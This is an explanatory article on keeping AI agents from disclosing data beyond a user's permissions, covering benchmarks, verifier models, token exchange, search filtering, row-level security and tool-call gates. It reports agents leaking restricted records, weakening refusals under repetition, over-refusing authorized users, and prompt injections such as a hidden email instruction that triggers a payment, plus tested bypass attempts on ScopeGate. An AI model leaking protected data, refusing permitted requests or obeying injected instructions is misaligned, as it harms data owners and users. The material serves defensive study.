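A clearer instruction did not reliably prevent leaks in a test by Chen and colleagues, who told agents at the start to preserve the boundaries between groups, distrust unauthorized flows of information and avoid disclosing protected content. They used one model, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, in two harnesses. Violations fell from 83% to 59% of scenarios in the first harness but stayed at 96% in the second. The instruction sometimes stopped an agent from writing protected information to a shared file, but the agent then repeated some of it while explaining its refusal. In the second harness, early refusals could weaken when the request was repeated.

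Yang and colleagues added a policy manifest to the prompt. It listed each user's verified identity, role and authority, and set out a procedure for resolving conflicts. They tested it on a different task, in which users give conflicting instructions and the model must follow the user with the highest authority. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points for one model and fell by 5.8 for another. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

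On the same task, they also removed the lower-ranking users' requests before they reached the model. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but seemed to lower Qwen3-30B's by 5.2, although that drop could be chance. The researchers suggest that the filter may remove context the model needs. That is a reasonable caution about filtering requests, but the experiment is weak evidence about filtering data, because it measured whether models carried out instructions and no one in it was trying to obtain a secret.

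A related experiment suggests why a model may not reliably follow even an explicit access rule. Yang and colleagues gave the most junior job title, often an intern, the highest authority, and stated in the prompt that authority follows ownership of the task, not the title. Three models did just as well under this arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly relied on a general assumption that senior people outrank junior ones. If a model has a similar assumption about data, it may follow a rule that keeps the salary table from Omar, the head of sales, less reliably than one that keeps it from Ana.

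### A second model as the checker

Another approach is to have one model prepare the answer and a second check it against the rules. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single prompt, using models that are now old and small. The models translated questions into SQL, the language of database queries, a task with clear right answers. The questions and databases came from two public collections, Spider and BIRD. Each database had four roles, ranging from one that could read everything to one that could read only a few harmless tables and columns.

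With one-step prompting, the model received the question, the role's permissions and a description of the database, and had to either write the query or reply "Access Denied". In the two-step version, the first model wrote a query without considering permissions. A verifier model then received the query, the user's identity and the policy, listed the tables and columns it used, and decided whether to allow the query.

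The table gives the F1 score for refusals for models given no worked examples in their prompts. F1 combines *precision*, the share of refusals that were correct, with *recall*, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused. A perfect system scores 1.

| Model | Spider, one step | Spider, with verifier | BIRD, one step | BIRD, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
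| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The verifier helped in every row, most of all with the weakest models. One likely reason is that a query, which names its tables and columns, is easier to check than a question like "How is Omar doing?" The verifier also never received the user's own words, so a claim to be covering for Hugo would not have reached it directly. Klisura and colleagues did not test this, because their users asked ordinary questions and did not try to persuade the models.

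A higher F1 score doesn't always mean fewer leaks. With GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, the share of forbidden requests that got through fell from 24% to 5%. With DeepSeek-R1 on Spider, it rose from 8% to 13%, and the F1 score improved only because the system wrongly refused fewer permitted requests. When GPT-4o-mini had worked examples in its prompt, adding the verifier lowered its score on both collections, although Klisura and colleagues write that the two-step version consistently did better.

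Every method did worse with longer policies. On BIRD, the two-step system scored 0.90 with short policies and 0.69 with long ones. Klisura and colleagues also tried *fine-tuning*, or training models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. The fine-tuned Mistral scored 0.93 on Spider, the collection it had trained on, but only 0.66 on BIRD. A company that fine-tuned a model on its current databases could expect a similar drop when it connected a new database.

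OrgAccess, another 2025 benchmark, tested models on the permissions of invented organisations. According to Klisura and colleagues, even GPT-4.1, then a strong model, struggled when several access rules interacted. The newer models in Muses-Bench are much more capable, but their gatekeeping task is simpler, with one resource and one list of names, so it doesn't show how well they would handle the overlapping rules in OrgAccess.

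To grade their models, Klisura and colleagues needed the correct decision for tens of thousands of requests. They got it from an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each request needed with those the role could read. A company that can state its rules that precisely can enforce them with such a program and doesn't need a model to make the decision.

ARBITER's results support the same conclusion. Lorenzo and colleagues tested it on descriptions of spells from *Dungeons & Dragons*. A user with the role of wizard could ask about a fireball but not about a cleric's healing spells, and one model checked both the request and the answer. With the best of four small models, ARBITER made the right decision for 85% of 389 requests, compared with 91% for a conventional filter that matched the user's role to labels on the documents. The recall figures imply that ARBITER let through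 about 23 of the 261 forbidden requests and the conventional filter about 5. Some of the conventional filter's errors occurred because the model behind it answered from general knowledge after the filter had withheld the document.

### When nobody states the rule

In all of these tests, the model had some kind of rule to follow. But companies also connect agents to each other, and an agent may then receive a request without any information about who originally made it. Suppose Ana's assistant can't open personnel records, so it passes her question to an HR agent that can. The HR agent would have to find out for itself what Ana is allowed to know.

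*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated company workflows from researchers at Microsoft and two universities, tested how often models do this. In the delegation test, an employee asks one legitimate planning question and never requests private data. An assistant that can search only a public directory passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security. The specialist's tool returns a full record, including four fields that the employee may not see. The specialist then replies to the assistant, which passes the answer to the employee.

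The researchers deliberately made the workflow vulnerable. The request did not include the employee's identity, the tool did not restrict access to individual fields, and the specialist's instructions encouraged it to trust the assistant and give complete answers. The restricted fields were also relevant to the question. However, the specialist could check by using a tool for sending questions back, which also returned the employee's verified identity and the fields the employee was allowed to see.

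Ten models each went through nine episodes. Specialists used the question tool in six of the 90 episodes, each time only after reading the full record. They asked, for example, which fiscal year applied or whether the employee could join a project. None asked who the employee was or what they were allowed to know. The replies contained that information anyway, but no specialist used it to limit the answer. The tool's description mentioned only sending a question to the other agent, which gave no particular indication that the tool would provide information about permissions.

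Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 episodes (78%), according to a model that judged the answers and had to support each finding with a quotation. The researchers had also planted a *canary*, a unique made-up string, in each restricted field, so any copy in an answer must have come from the record. Canaries appeared in only 32 of the answers because the specialists often paraphrased. For example, a restricted forecast came out as "18% unfavorable variance". A separate program that searched for typical phrases gave the same result as the judge in 84 of the 90 episodes, so the 78% figure is probably close to right. A company that scans its agent's answers for exact copies of confidential text could miss paraphrased leaks.

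Disclosure ranged from one of nine episodes for one model to all nine for four others. When a workflow left out the access check, most of these models did not add one themselves. The researchers chose the conditions to make leaks likely, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often deployed agents leak. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the employee's verified permissions were included with the request. They found no unauthorized disclosures in 20 new episodes with one model.

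### One chance in a hundred, many times

Suppose each of Ana's attempts to get the salary table has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disclosure is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one disclosure}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.01, Ana has a 50% chance of at least one disclosure after 69 attempts and a 63% chance after 100. The formula gives the same result whether she makes all 100 attempts herself or 100 colleagues each try once.

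| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the overall chance of a leak at 1% over a hundred attempts, the model may fail only about once in 10,000. If *N* independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, so the deployer would need some 30,000 tests without a leak to show that the model is this reliable. GPT-5.2's perfect privacy score came from 216 conversations. Even if these were a random sample of real ones, the score would be compatible with a leak in up to 1.4% of conversations. When Yang and colleagues had a different model play the users in some of the scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 96.5.

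A benchmark score doesn't give the value of *p*. GLM-5.3's privacy score of 98.1 does not mean that *p* is 1.9%, because the score is an average over users in scenarios that researchers wrote to be difficult, and each conversation can include several requests. Real attempts also aren't independent. A model that refuses a question for a stable reason will probably refuse it again, so repeating the question helps Ana less than the formula suggests. But if she learns from each refusal and rewords her request, her chances improve over time. The formula can help work out how reliable a gatekeeper would have to be, but it can't predict how long a particular agent will keep a secret.

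### Where a model's judgement helps

A model can detect problems that an access check can't. If Ana gets it to work out Omar's commission from documents she may read, it can identify the result as an individual's pay. When Hugo asks about a salary in a shared channel, a model told where he asked might identify the channel as the wrong place for the answer. Enforcing the audience rule would also prevent the second disclosure, if the system has accurate permissions for everyone in the channel.

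EAIR contains some evidence for this kind of judgement. In the 30 HR episodes, the specialist's tool returned the employee's pay with the other fields, and the specialist had no rule against sharing it, but pay never reached the person who asked. Models may have learned in training that salaries are private, or pay may have been less relevant to the question than the other fields. Performance ratings, however, appeared in 21 of the 30 answers, as did information about whether someone was on a performance improvement plan or being watched for other reasons. The company's rules equally prohibited disclosing any of this information. The assistant that relayed the answers could have caught what the specialists missed, but it stopped only 3 of 73 disclosures.

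Such uneven judgement is still useful if the system has already limited the data to what the user may read. Let *J* be the documents that the model considers appropriate to use in an answer. With an access check in front of the model, Ana can get at most

$$P(\mathrm{Ana}) \cap J \subseteq P(\mathrm{Ana})$$

Even if the model's judgement fails completely and *J* includes everything, she gets only the handbook and the sales pipeline. With prompt-based authorization, the limit is *P*(agent) ∩ *J*, so the same failure gives her all four documents. Klisura and colleagues also recommend combining a model's awareness of permissions with structured checks.

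The remaining problem is over-refusal. Hugo would soon go back to opening the salary table himself if a second layer refused him four times in ten, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with authorized users in Muses-Bench. When the permissions allow a disclosure, the agent can offer him a private reply instead of refusing. If the agent has misjudged the situation, he only has to click once to get his answer.

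## How can permissions be enforced outside the model?

The company needs a *policy enforcement point* to limit Ana to documents 1 and 2 whatever the model decides. This is a component outside the model that allows or blocks requests. Surapani and colleagues point out that, unlike a rule in a prompt, it can also record each decision for an auditor to check.

A company can enforce permissions in the server that issues tokens, the search program or database, and the software that runs tool calls. Most agents need checks in more than one of these places, because each handles only part of a request.

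### Token exchange

To work with Ana's permissions, the agent needs a token that represents her and that the document store will accept. *Token exchange*, an OAuth standard (RFC 8693), provides one. Suppose the document store offers its own search tool, which the agent can call directly.

1. Ana signs in to the chat application, which receives a token identifying her and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent sends Ana's token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the document store. It also proves its own identity, for example with a second token.
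3. The authorization server checks that both tokens are genuine and current. It then decides whether this agent may act for Ana and which scopes to grant.
4. The server signs a new token and returns it to the agent.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its search request. The document store checks the signature and looks for Ana on the access lists.

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
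{
  "sub": "ana@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "company-agent" },
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "aud": "https://documents.company.example",
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

The "sub" field (subject) names the user, and "act" (actor) names the agent using her authority. "Scope" is the kind of action the token permits, and "exp" is its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. "Aud" (audience) names the service that should accept the token, not the people who read an answer. The signature lets the document store detect any change, so neither Ana nor the model can replace her name with Hugo's.

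The standard also allows tokens without an "act" field. With such a token, the document store can still apply Ana's permissions, but its logs won't show whether Ana or the agent made a request.

### Why a service may not pass a token on

Suppose the document store needs Omar's job title from the HR system to finish the search. The easiest solution would be to forward the token it has just received, but the Model Context Protocol forbids its servers from doing this. Forwarding would work only if the HR system accepted tokens meant for other services. Any server that received a token from one of Ana's agents, even a badly secured weather server, could then use it to read her HR file. The HR system's logs would also attribute the document store's request to the agent.

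The document store has to request its own token for the HR system instead. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) explain in *Delegation Without Trust* that the protocol's July 2026 rules require each token request to name the server the token is for. This stops a server from reusing a token elsewhere, but a thief can still use a stolen bearer token at the service that accepts it. Other standards prevent this by tying the token to a secret key that only the agent holds.

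### Why naming the agent doesn't limit it

The "act" field records who is using Ana's authority, but it doesn't remove anything from what the token permits. To limit access, either the authorization server or the document store has to compare the request with both parties' permissions. If *u* is the user and *a* the agent, the agent should be able to read only

$$P(u) \cap P(a)$$

This intersection combines the agent's permissions with those of the person asking, while the one for a shared channel covers everyone who reads the answer. Suppose a sales agent may read the handbook and the sales pipeline. It can read both for Ana or Omar, but only the handbook for Hugo. If the system checked only the agent's permissions, Hugo could use it to read the sales pipeline. If the system checked only Hugo's permissions, a customer's email with hidden instructions could make the agent open the salary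 table, which Hugo may read but the agent never needs.

An authorization server often can't control access document by document, because a scope such as "documents:read" covers all of them. Surapani and colleagues describe an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a token carry details of a specific transaction. Producing those details is harder. When a user writes "triage these tickets", a person or system must turn that request into a list of permitted records, recipients and actions, and there is no settled way to do so.

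### Okta's finance server

Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test in which token exchange gave an agent access to every salary in a company. Okta set up a finance server with three scopes: reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay, and changing pay. It then had an agent request these scopes for an engineer, a compensation planner and a chief financial officer, adding one at a time.

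Okta ran the test with two versions of the agent. The first was registered as a *service app*, an ordinary program with its own grants, and used token exchange to get tokens. The second had its own identity in the company directory and used a newer method called Cross-App Access. The table shows which versions received a token.

| User | Read own pay | Also read all pay | Also change pay |
|---|---|---|---|
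| Charlie, engineer, may read his own pay | Both | Service app only | Service app only |
| Alice, planner, may read all pay | Both | Both | Service app only |
| Bob, chief financial officer, may do all three | Both | Both | Both |

The service app got all nine tokens it requested, including three that exceeded the user's permissions. Cross-App Access refused those three requests instead of narrowing them to the scopes the user was allowed.

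Okta says the failure happens because the access decision no longer takes the user into account. But the published token that permitted reading every salary did name Charlie as its subject, so the server recorded whom the agent was acting for without checking what he was allowed to do. In the second version, an intermediate token named both Charlie and the agent and still listed the scope for all salaries. The request failed only at the next step, when the authorization server applied its policy.

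This demonstration came from Okta, which sells the product that passed and helped write the method it uses. Both versions ran on Okta's own authorization server. Token exchange allows a server to check Charlie's groups before granting a scope, so the test shows that this configuration is dangerous, not that the standard is unsafe. The evidence also consists of issued tokens rather than disclosed salaries, and a finance server that checked its own access list could still have refused Charlie.

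### Filtering search results

With a correct token, the document store can easily check whether Ana may open a particular file. Search is harder because the program has to pick a few passages from the whole index. Suppose Ana asks how staffing costs in sales are changing, and seven of the ten most relevant passages come from the salary table and the restructuring plan.

| When the program checks permissions | What enters the model's context |
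|---|---|
| Never | Ten passages, seven of them forbidden |
| After ranking | The three permitted passages |
| Before ranking | Ten permitted passages: the same three and the next seven that Ana may read |

Filtering after ranking protects the seven forbidden passages, as long as the filter runs before the model receives any text. But Ana's answer is then based on three passages instead of ten. If all ten had been forbidden, the agent would have found nothing, even if the eleventh passage answered her question.

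The program can compensate by fetching more candidates than it needs. If 70% of passages are forbidden throughout the ranking, Ana will be allowed to read about fifteen of fifty candidates. This works less well in a large company. If she is allowed to read only 1% of the passages, and these are no more relevant to her question than the rest, there is about a 60% chance that she can read none of the fifty.

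*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) measured this effect with a search program that fetched five times as many passages as it needed and then filtered them. Here, *recall* means the share of the correct top five passages that the search returned.

| Passages in the index | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2% |

No forbidden passage got through at any size, but at 50,000 passages this was mainly because the search returned almost nothing. Applying the permission filter during the search kept recall at 100%, and Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that can do this.

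### How much do these filters prevent?

Arceo and Narsing also tested whether one *tenant*, a customer or department that shares a system with others, could retrieve another's documents. They created finance, engineering and legal tenants with 100 documents each and sent 300 cross-tenant queries, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. Without a permission filter, 98% to 100% of these queries returned another tenant's data, while none did with the filter. The filter also blocked all 90 additional queries that contained prompt injections, because nothing in a query can change which tenant the user belongs to.

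The results of zero depend on the system identifying the tenant correctly and on every document having the right label. Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, were testing a framework they helped develop. The more useful result is that the filter and the sign-in check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds.

The filter also has to run somewhere the user can't control. In one configuration, the user's own application called the filtered search, and again nothing leaked. But an adversarial user who controls that application could call the unfiltered search instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore run the search and the tools on the server, which made responses about three seconds slower in their tests.

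*Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 studies by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), concludes that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. (This Liu is not the author of the audience rule.) For late checks, the survey cites a study by Namboothiri in which 86.1% of queries exposed unauthorized text. That figure may include queries where a filter removed the text before it reached the model, which is less serious. For early checks, the survey cites Arceo and Narsing, but their system leaked nothing whether it filtered before or after ranking. Their results show that filtering earlier improves recall, not confidentiality.

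Early filtering is still the better default. With a late filter, the program briefly holds forbidden text in memory, and a log or cache may store it before the filter runs.

### Row-level security

The survey's other evidence for early checks is a drop in leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, which it attributes to row-level security in the database. The figures, from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), are weaker evidence than they seem. The 0.2%, or two queries, came from a simulated bug in an application's filter, so it doesn't estimate how often real filters fail. The separate search database in the comparison was also simulated, using tables in an ordinary PostgreSQL database.

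The query that Budigi and Sirigiri published for the safe version does not use a row-level security policy either. Instead, it includes a condition that the user must be on the document's list of permitted users. A developer who writes another query for the same table can leave that condition out, although Budigi and Sirigiri write that nobody can forget such a filter.

A row-level security policy belongs to the table, so the database applies it to every query from an account that isn't exempt. In PostgreSQL, a policy for the company's documents could look like this:

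```sql
ALTER TABLE documents ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY permitted_readers ON documents
FOR SELECT
USING (current_setting('app.user') = ANY (permitted_users));
```

Before each request, the application sets "app.user" to the name from the sign-in. When the agent searches on Ana's behalf, the database returns no rows from the salary table, even if a developer has forgotten every other filter.

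This protects the data only if the setting is right. Applications often reuse open database connections, so a connection still set to Hugo could serve Ana's next request. An agent that writes its own SQL is a greater risk, because the model could write a command that changes "app.user" to Hugo. Giving each user a separate database login avoids this problem, since the connection then belongs to Ana whatever the model writes.

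Either kind of filter can miss relevant passages that the user is allowed to see. Even within a single query, some search indexes pick a limited set of candidates first and apply the filter afterwards. A deployer should therefore test how many permitted passages a user with narrow access gets.

### Permissions built into the index

A company can also avoid filters by giving each group of readers a separate index, but it must then store shared documents several times. A more recent idea is to keep one index and build the permissions into it. Search programs represent each passage as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers, and rank passages by how closely their numbers match those of the question. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) examines methods that alter these numbers with a different secret for each access policy, so that a question matches only documents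 under the same policy.

One method attaches an extra block of numbers, or anchor, to each embedding. Anchors for different policies are at right angles, so they contribute nothing to each other's match score. If *q* and *e* are the embeddings of the question and the passage, both of length 1, and *M* is the length of the anchor, the scores are

$$\text{same policy: } \frac{q \cdot e + M^2}{1 + M^2}, \qquad \text{different policy: } \frac{q' \cdot e'}{1 + M^2}$$

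where the primes mark embeddings that the method may also have rotated. Both products lie between −1 and 1. The lowest possible numerator under the same policy is therefore *M*² − 1, and the highest under a different policy is 1. If *M*² is greater than 2, every permitted passage ranks above every forbidden one, however relevant the forbidden one is.

This guarantee covers only the order of the results. If Ana's policy has three passages and the program returns the top ten, the other seven results are still forbidden passages unless something removes them.

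Nouyep and colleagues tested several published methods and found that the methods kept policies apart well and preserved search quality, but protected the embeddings themselves much less well. A user who obtained a few hundred pairs of original and altered embeddings from another policy could recover that policy's other embeddings, and with more pairs could forge questions that matched its documents. This attack is demanding because getting the pairs would require help from the company that hosts the index, but hiding data from that company is one of the main reasons to use these methods instead of an ordinary filter.

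### When the permission labels are wrong

Every filter relies on labels that record who may read each passage. In a test by Liu and colleagues on a collection of 192 documents, the filter blocked unauthorized documents when the labels were complete. The researchers then removed 12.5% of the labels and let the filter treat unlabelled documents as open to everyone, and the models copied protected text word for word in 9.4% to 12.5% of cases. A filter with fail-safe defaults would have hidden the unlabelled documents.

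A safe default doesn't help if a label is present but wrong. Some search programs follow links between documents, and Liu and colleagues report that Thornton's defences for these programs remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels were randomly corrupted. These programs have another risk, because a passage Ana is allowed to read can link to one she isn't. According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Thornton's system checks permissions again at each link.

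Filtering the finished answer is a poor substitute for any of these checks. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed phrases of eight words or word fragments that matched a protected source. The filter stopped the model from copying long passages, but an attacker who adapted each question to the previous answer recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts within three questions, compared with 3.3% after one.

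### Which tools and which calls

*Capability gating* means deciding in advance which tools an agent has. For example, the customer support agent might have a tool that looks up orders but none that issues refunds. *Per-call authorization* means checking each tool call, with its actual arguments, against a policy before it runs. When customer 4417 is signed in, this check allows a lookup for 4417 and blocks one for 4418. Capability gating permits both lookups because they use the same tool.

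*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorized.

LangChain finds the tool that the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. An attacker's account number can pass this check because it can have the right form. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the permitted actions and the access key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and currency that the model supplied.

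These are not software flaws in the usual sense, and Mellafe Zuvic does not claim they are. The toolkits leave authorization to the developers who use them, who can add a check or a human approval step. The audit also covered only public code, so Stripe's own servers may apply further checks. Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about three toolkits after running a test on LangGraph and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen.

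### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a program called ScopeGate that sits between the model and its tools. It applies these rules in order and blocks the call at the first failure:

- The tool must be on the policy's list.
- Restricted arguments, such as an account number, must have a permitted value.
- A payment must be a valid number within a set limit.
- An action that changes something may need a unique key, so that a repeated call can't carry it out twice.
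- An error in the check itself blocks the call.

The policy has to come from outside the model. If the model could add account numbers to the permitted list, the same hidden instruction that changed the call could also change the list. For the support agent, the application would put account number 4417 on the list at sign-in and keep the list fixed for the whole conversation.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payments to an attacker's account, and ScopeGate blocked the identical call. Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared ways to get around ScopeGate's check, including invisible characters, lookalike letters and malformed amounts. None worked on the final version. An earlier version had let through the special value "not a number" because any comparison with that value is false, so the test for amounts above the limit didn't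 catch it.

In another test, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal and could adapt its next attempt. Over 40 rounds, it made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In the other rounds, it made nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones, and ScopeGate allowed the legitimate calls.

One person designed, built and tested ScopeGate, but the code is public, so others can repeat the tests. The results of 0 out of 48 and 0 out of 29 show that it withstood these particular attacks. Because ScopeGate always returns the same answer to the same call, repeating these attacks would add little, and the remaining risk lies in inputs that nobody has tried. It blocked none of ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would block legitimate calls in ordinary work.

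### What a check on the call can miss

ScopeGate does not control the text that the agent returns to the user. This matters for Ana's question because the agent's call is a search for "Omar salary", and neither the tool nor the argument is forbidden. Hugo's agent might send the same call. Checking the arguments works well when they identify a record, such as an order number, but with free text, the records involved are unknown until the search has run. The document store therefore also has to check the results against Ana's permissions.

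Two tool calls can be harmless alone but harmful together, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. A check that evaluates each call separately will allow both. Catching the combination requires tracking where information goes between calls, which is known as information-flow control.

Another possible weak point is the information a policy uses, often attributes such as the purpose of a request or the sensitivity of a document. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the model supplies these attributes, the policy relies on the component it is supposed to control. For example, a rule that opens the salary table "for payroll purposes" offers little protection if the agent chooses the purpose.

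Even a correct check can approve more access than a task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions an agent needs depend on its plan. If Hugo wants to know whether average pay in sales rose, the agent could read a one-line summary or the whole salary table. Hugo has every permission needed to read the table, so a check would approve that plan, but reading the summary discloses less to the agent and to anyone who later sees the conversation.

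### Copies, summaries and caches

These checks usually take little time compared with running the model. Keeping the permissions up to date is harder, because search indexes often hold copies of the documents and their access lists. Budigi and Sirigiri avoid separate copies by storing documents, embeddings and permissions in one database, which updates all three together. In their simulation of separate systems, the systems were inconsistent for an average of 3.54 milliseconds after each change. That figure measures only the time between two writes in a test. An index that copies its access lists overnight can be out of date for most of a day.

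A single database may not be practical for a very large company either. For collections of hundreds of millions of documents, Budigi and Sirigiri recommend moving older ones to a specialised search database, which again creates a second copy of the data.

Deleting a document from an index may not remove it completely. Liu and colleagues cite research by Chakraborttii and others showing that some indexes keep the embeddings of deleted passages until someone rebuilds the index. The research also shows that an attacker with access to the stored data can partly reconstruct the text from those embeddings.

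Cached answers need permission checks too. Suppose Hugo asks about pay in the sales department and the agent saves its answer to avoid repeating the work. If Ana asks the same question and the cache matches questions only by wording, she gets Hugo's answer without a new search, even if she isn't allowed to see it. The cache has to store the permissions required for each saved answer or summary and check them before reusing it.

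A long conversation can cause the same problem for a single user. If Omar's agent quotes a paragraph from the restructuring plan at eleven and he loses access to the plan at noon, the paragraph is still in the agent's context. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorization again at every turn, which can keep the paragraph out of later answers, although Omar has already read it.

### No user, or a user who loses access

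A scheduled agent has no freshly signed-in user, so it has no user token to exchange. Unless the company has stored a user's permission in advance, the agent has to use its own account. There is then no user whose permissions can limit the agent's, and the natural replacement is to limit the agent to data that everyone on the distribution list is also allowed to see.

A user can also lose access while an agent is working. The access tokens in Okta's test were valid for an hour. Suppose Omar's agent gets one at 11:59 and he loses access to the restructuring plan at noon. If the document store checks Omar against the current access list on each request, it will reject the agent's requests for the plan from noon. If it relies only on the scopes in the token, it may keep serving the plan until 12:59, unless someone revokes the token and the revocation reaches the store.

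Shorter token lifetimes reduce this delay but can interrupt long tasks. Surapani and colleagues also describe the reverse problem, where a token still works after the task is finished. They suggest limiting how many times an agent can use a token, rechecking its authority at set points, and asking a person to approve serious actions. If the agent asks too often, however, people choose "remember my approval", which makes its access permanent again.

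### Chains of agents

An agent may pass part of its task to a second agent, which may pass part of that to a third. If *A*₀ is the authority that the user gave the first agent, each later agent should receive no more than the one before it:

$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \dots$$

Surapani and colleagues describe how a read-only task can lead to an unauthorised payment when its limits aren't passed between agents. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read. One email contains a hidden instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through, and the payment service can't detect that the user never authorised it.

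Token exchange can record such a chain by nesting one "act" field inside another, but the record doesn't itself narrow permissions. Some tokens, such as *macaroons*, let anyone who holds them add a restriction, such as "read only" or "expires in five minutes", that nobody can later remove. *AgentCap* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool calls. It issues signed permissions that are tied to one agent and one session and limit the action, resource and time. An agent cannot give another agent more permission than it has. Such permissions resemble the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. *AgentCap* reports that no attack from two standard prompt injection collections succeeded with GPT-5.4.

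Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much narrowing reduces the damage from a compromised agent, using 2,000 randomly generated scenarios in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the first agent passed on its own broad token, the compromised agent could take all 8,100 actions. When each step narrowed the authority, the compromised agent could take an average of 1.5 actions.

The 8,100 is the size of the environment Dantuluri and Sundi chose, so its ratio to the lower number means little. The lower number matters more because it depends on the task and stays the same as the company adds systems. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on these principles. Their test also assumed that the system could reliably identify each agent, and an attacker who could impersonate an agent was able to use that agent's stolen token.

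Strict narrowing can block legitimate requests, because companies often use specialist agents for their broader read access. Suppose Ana is entitled to know the average salary in her department but not the individual salaries. Her assistant has only her permissions, so it can't give an HR agent the right to read the salary table, which the HR agent needs to calculate the average. If the HR agent uses its own access instead, its authority no longer comes from Ana, and the company is relying on the agent to return only the average.

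The company can avoid this by having an ordinary program calculate the averages and save them as a fifth document with its own access list. Ana's agent then requests something she is allowed to read, and no agent in the chain needs extra authority. Someone still has to make sure the program leaves out departments with only one employee.

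## Is an agent safe if it can read only what its user can read?

Suppose Ana's company replaces its shared account with delegated access throughout, so that its agent *mirrors* each user and can read exactly what the person asking can read. The exposure that the shared account created then disappears for every user *u*:

$$\mathrm{Exposed}(u) = P(u) \setminus P(u) = \varnothing$$

However Ana words her question about Omar's pay, the model never receives the salary table, so it has no figure to reveal.

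This protection relies on two assumptions: that the company's recorded permissions match what it wants people to read, and that the agent's instructions come from the person whose permissions it uses. Either can be false even when every access check works correctly.

### Permissions wider than the company intended

Two years ago, let's say, a colleague of Hugo's saved a copy of the salary table in a project folder and created a link that lets anyone in the company open it. The project ended and everyone forgot the folder. If *I(u)* is the set of documents that the company intends *u* to read, the documents at risk are now

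$$\mathrm{Overshared}(u) = P(u) \setminus I(u)$$

Ana can read the forgotten copy, so an agent with the same read access can find it and tell her what Omar earns. *Oversharing* means permissions that are technically valid but wider than the organisation intended.

John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, names the usual causes of oversharing: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. Copilot uses each person's own permissions, but that doesn't help here, because a forgotten link gives Ana real permission to view the file. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies introducing Copilot.

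In the fictional TikTok video that John's title refers to, an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen many cases in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access. He gave no numbers or names in that statement, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. Windows Central quoted a Microsoft employee who made a similar point about Copilot, using salaries as the example, and reported that a fix could take years.

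Bargury says this happens because companies designed their permission systems for people and relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees. Ana could always have found the copy by opening folders one after another, but few employees would spend days doing that, while an agent can search all the folders in seconds.

Ordinary workplace search had already removed some of this effort, because Ana could have typed "salary" into a search box. An agent can also find a file by its meaning when she doesn't know what words it contains, and it can use a file she never asked for. Brenda wanted help with her goals and had no reason to search for a restructuring plan. Oversharing used to matter mainly when someone went looking, but an agent can expose overshared files even to people who ask innocent questions.

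### How much access goes unused?

Oso, which sells authorization software, and the data security company Cyera tried to measure how much access employees have but don't use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days.

| What Oso and Cyera measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Permissions that workers used | 4% |
| Workers who took any action in most applications | 4% |
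| Available permissions that these active workers used | 17% |
| Reachable sensitive records that workers opened | 9% |
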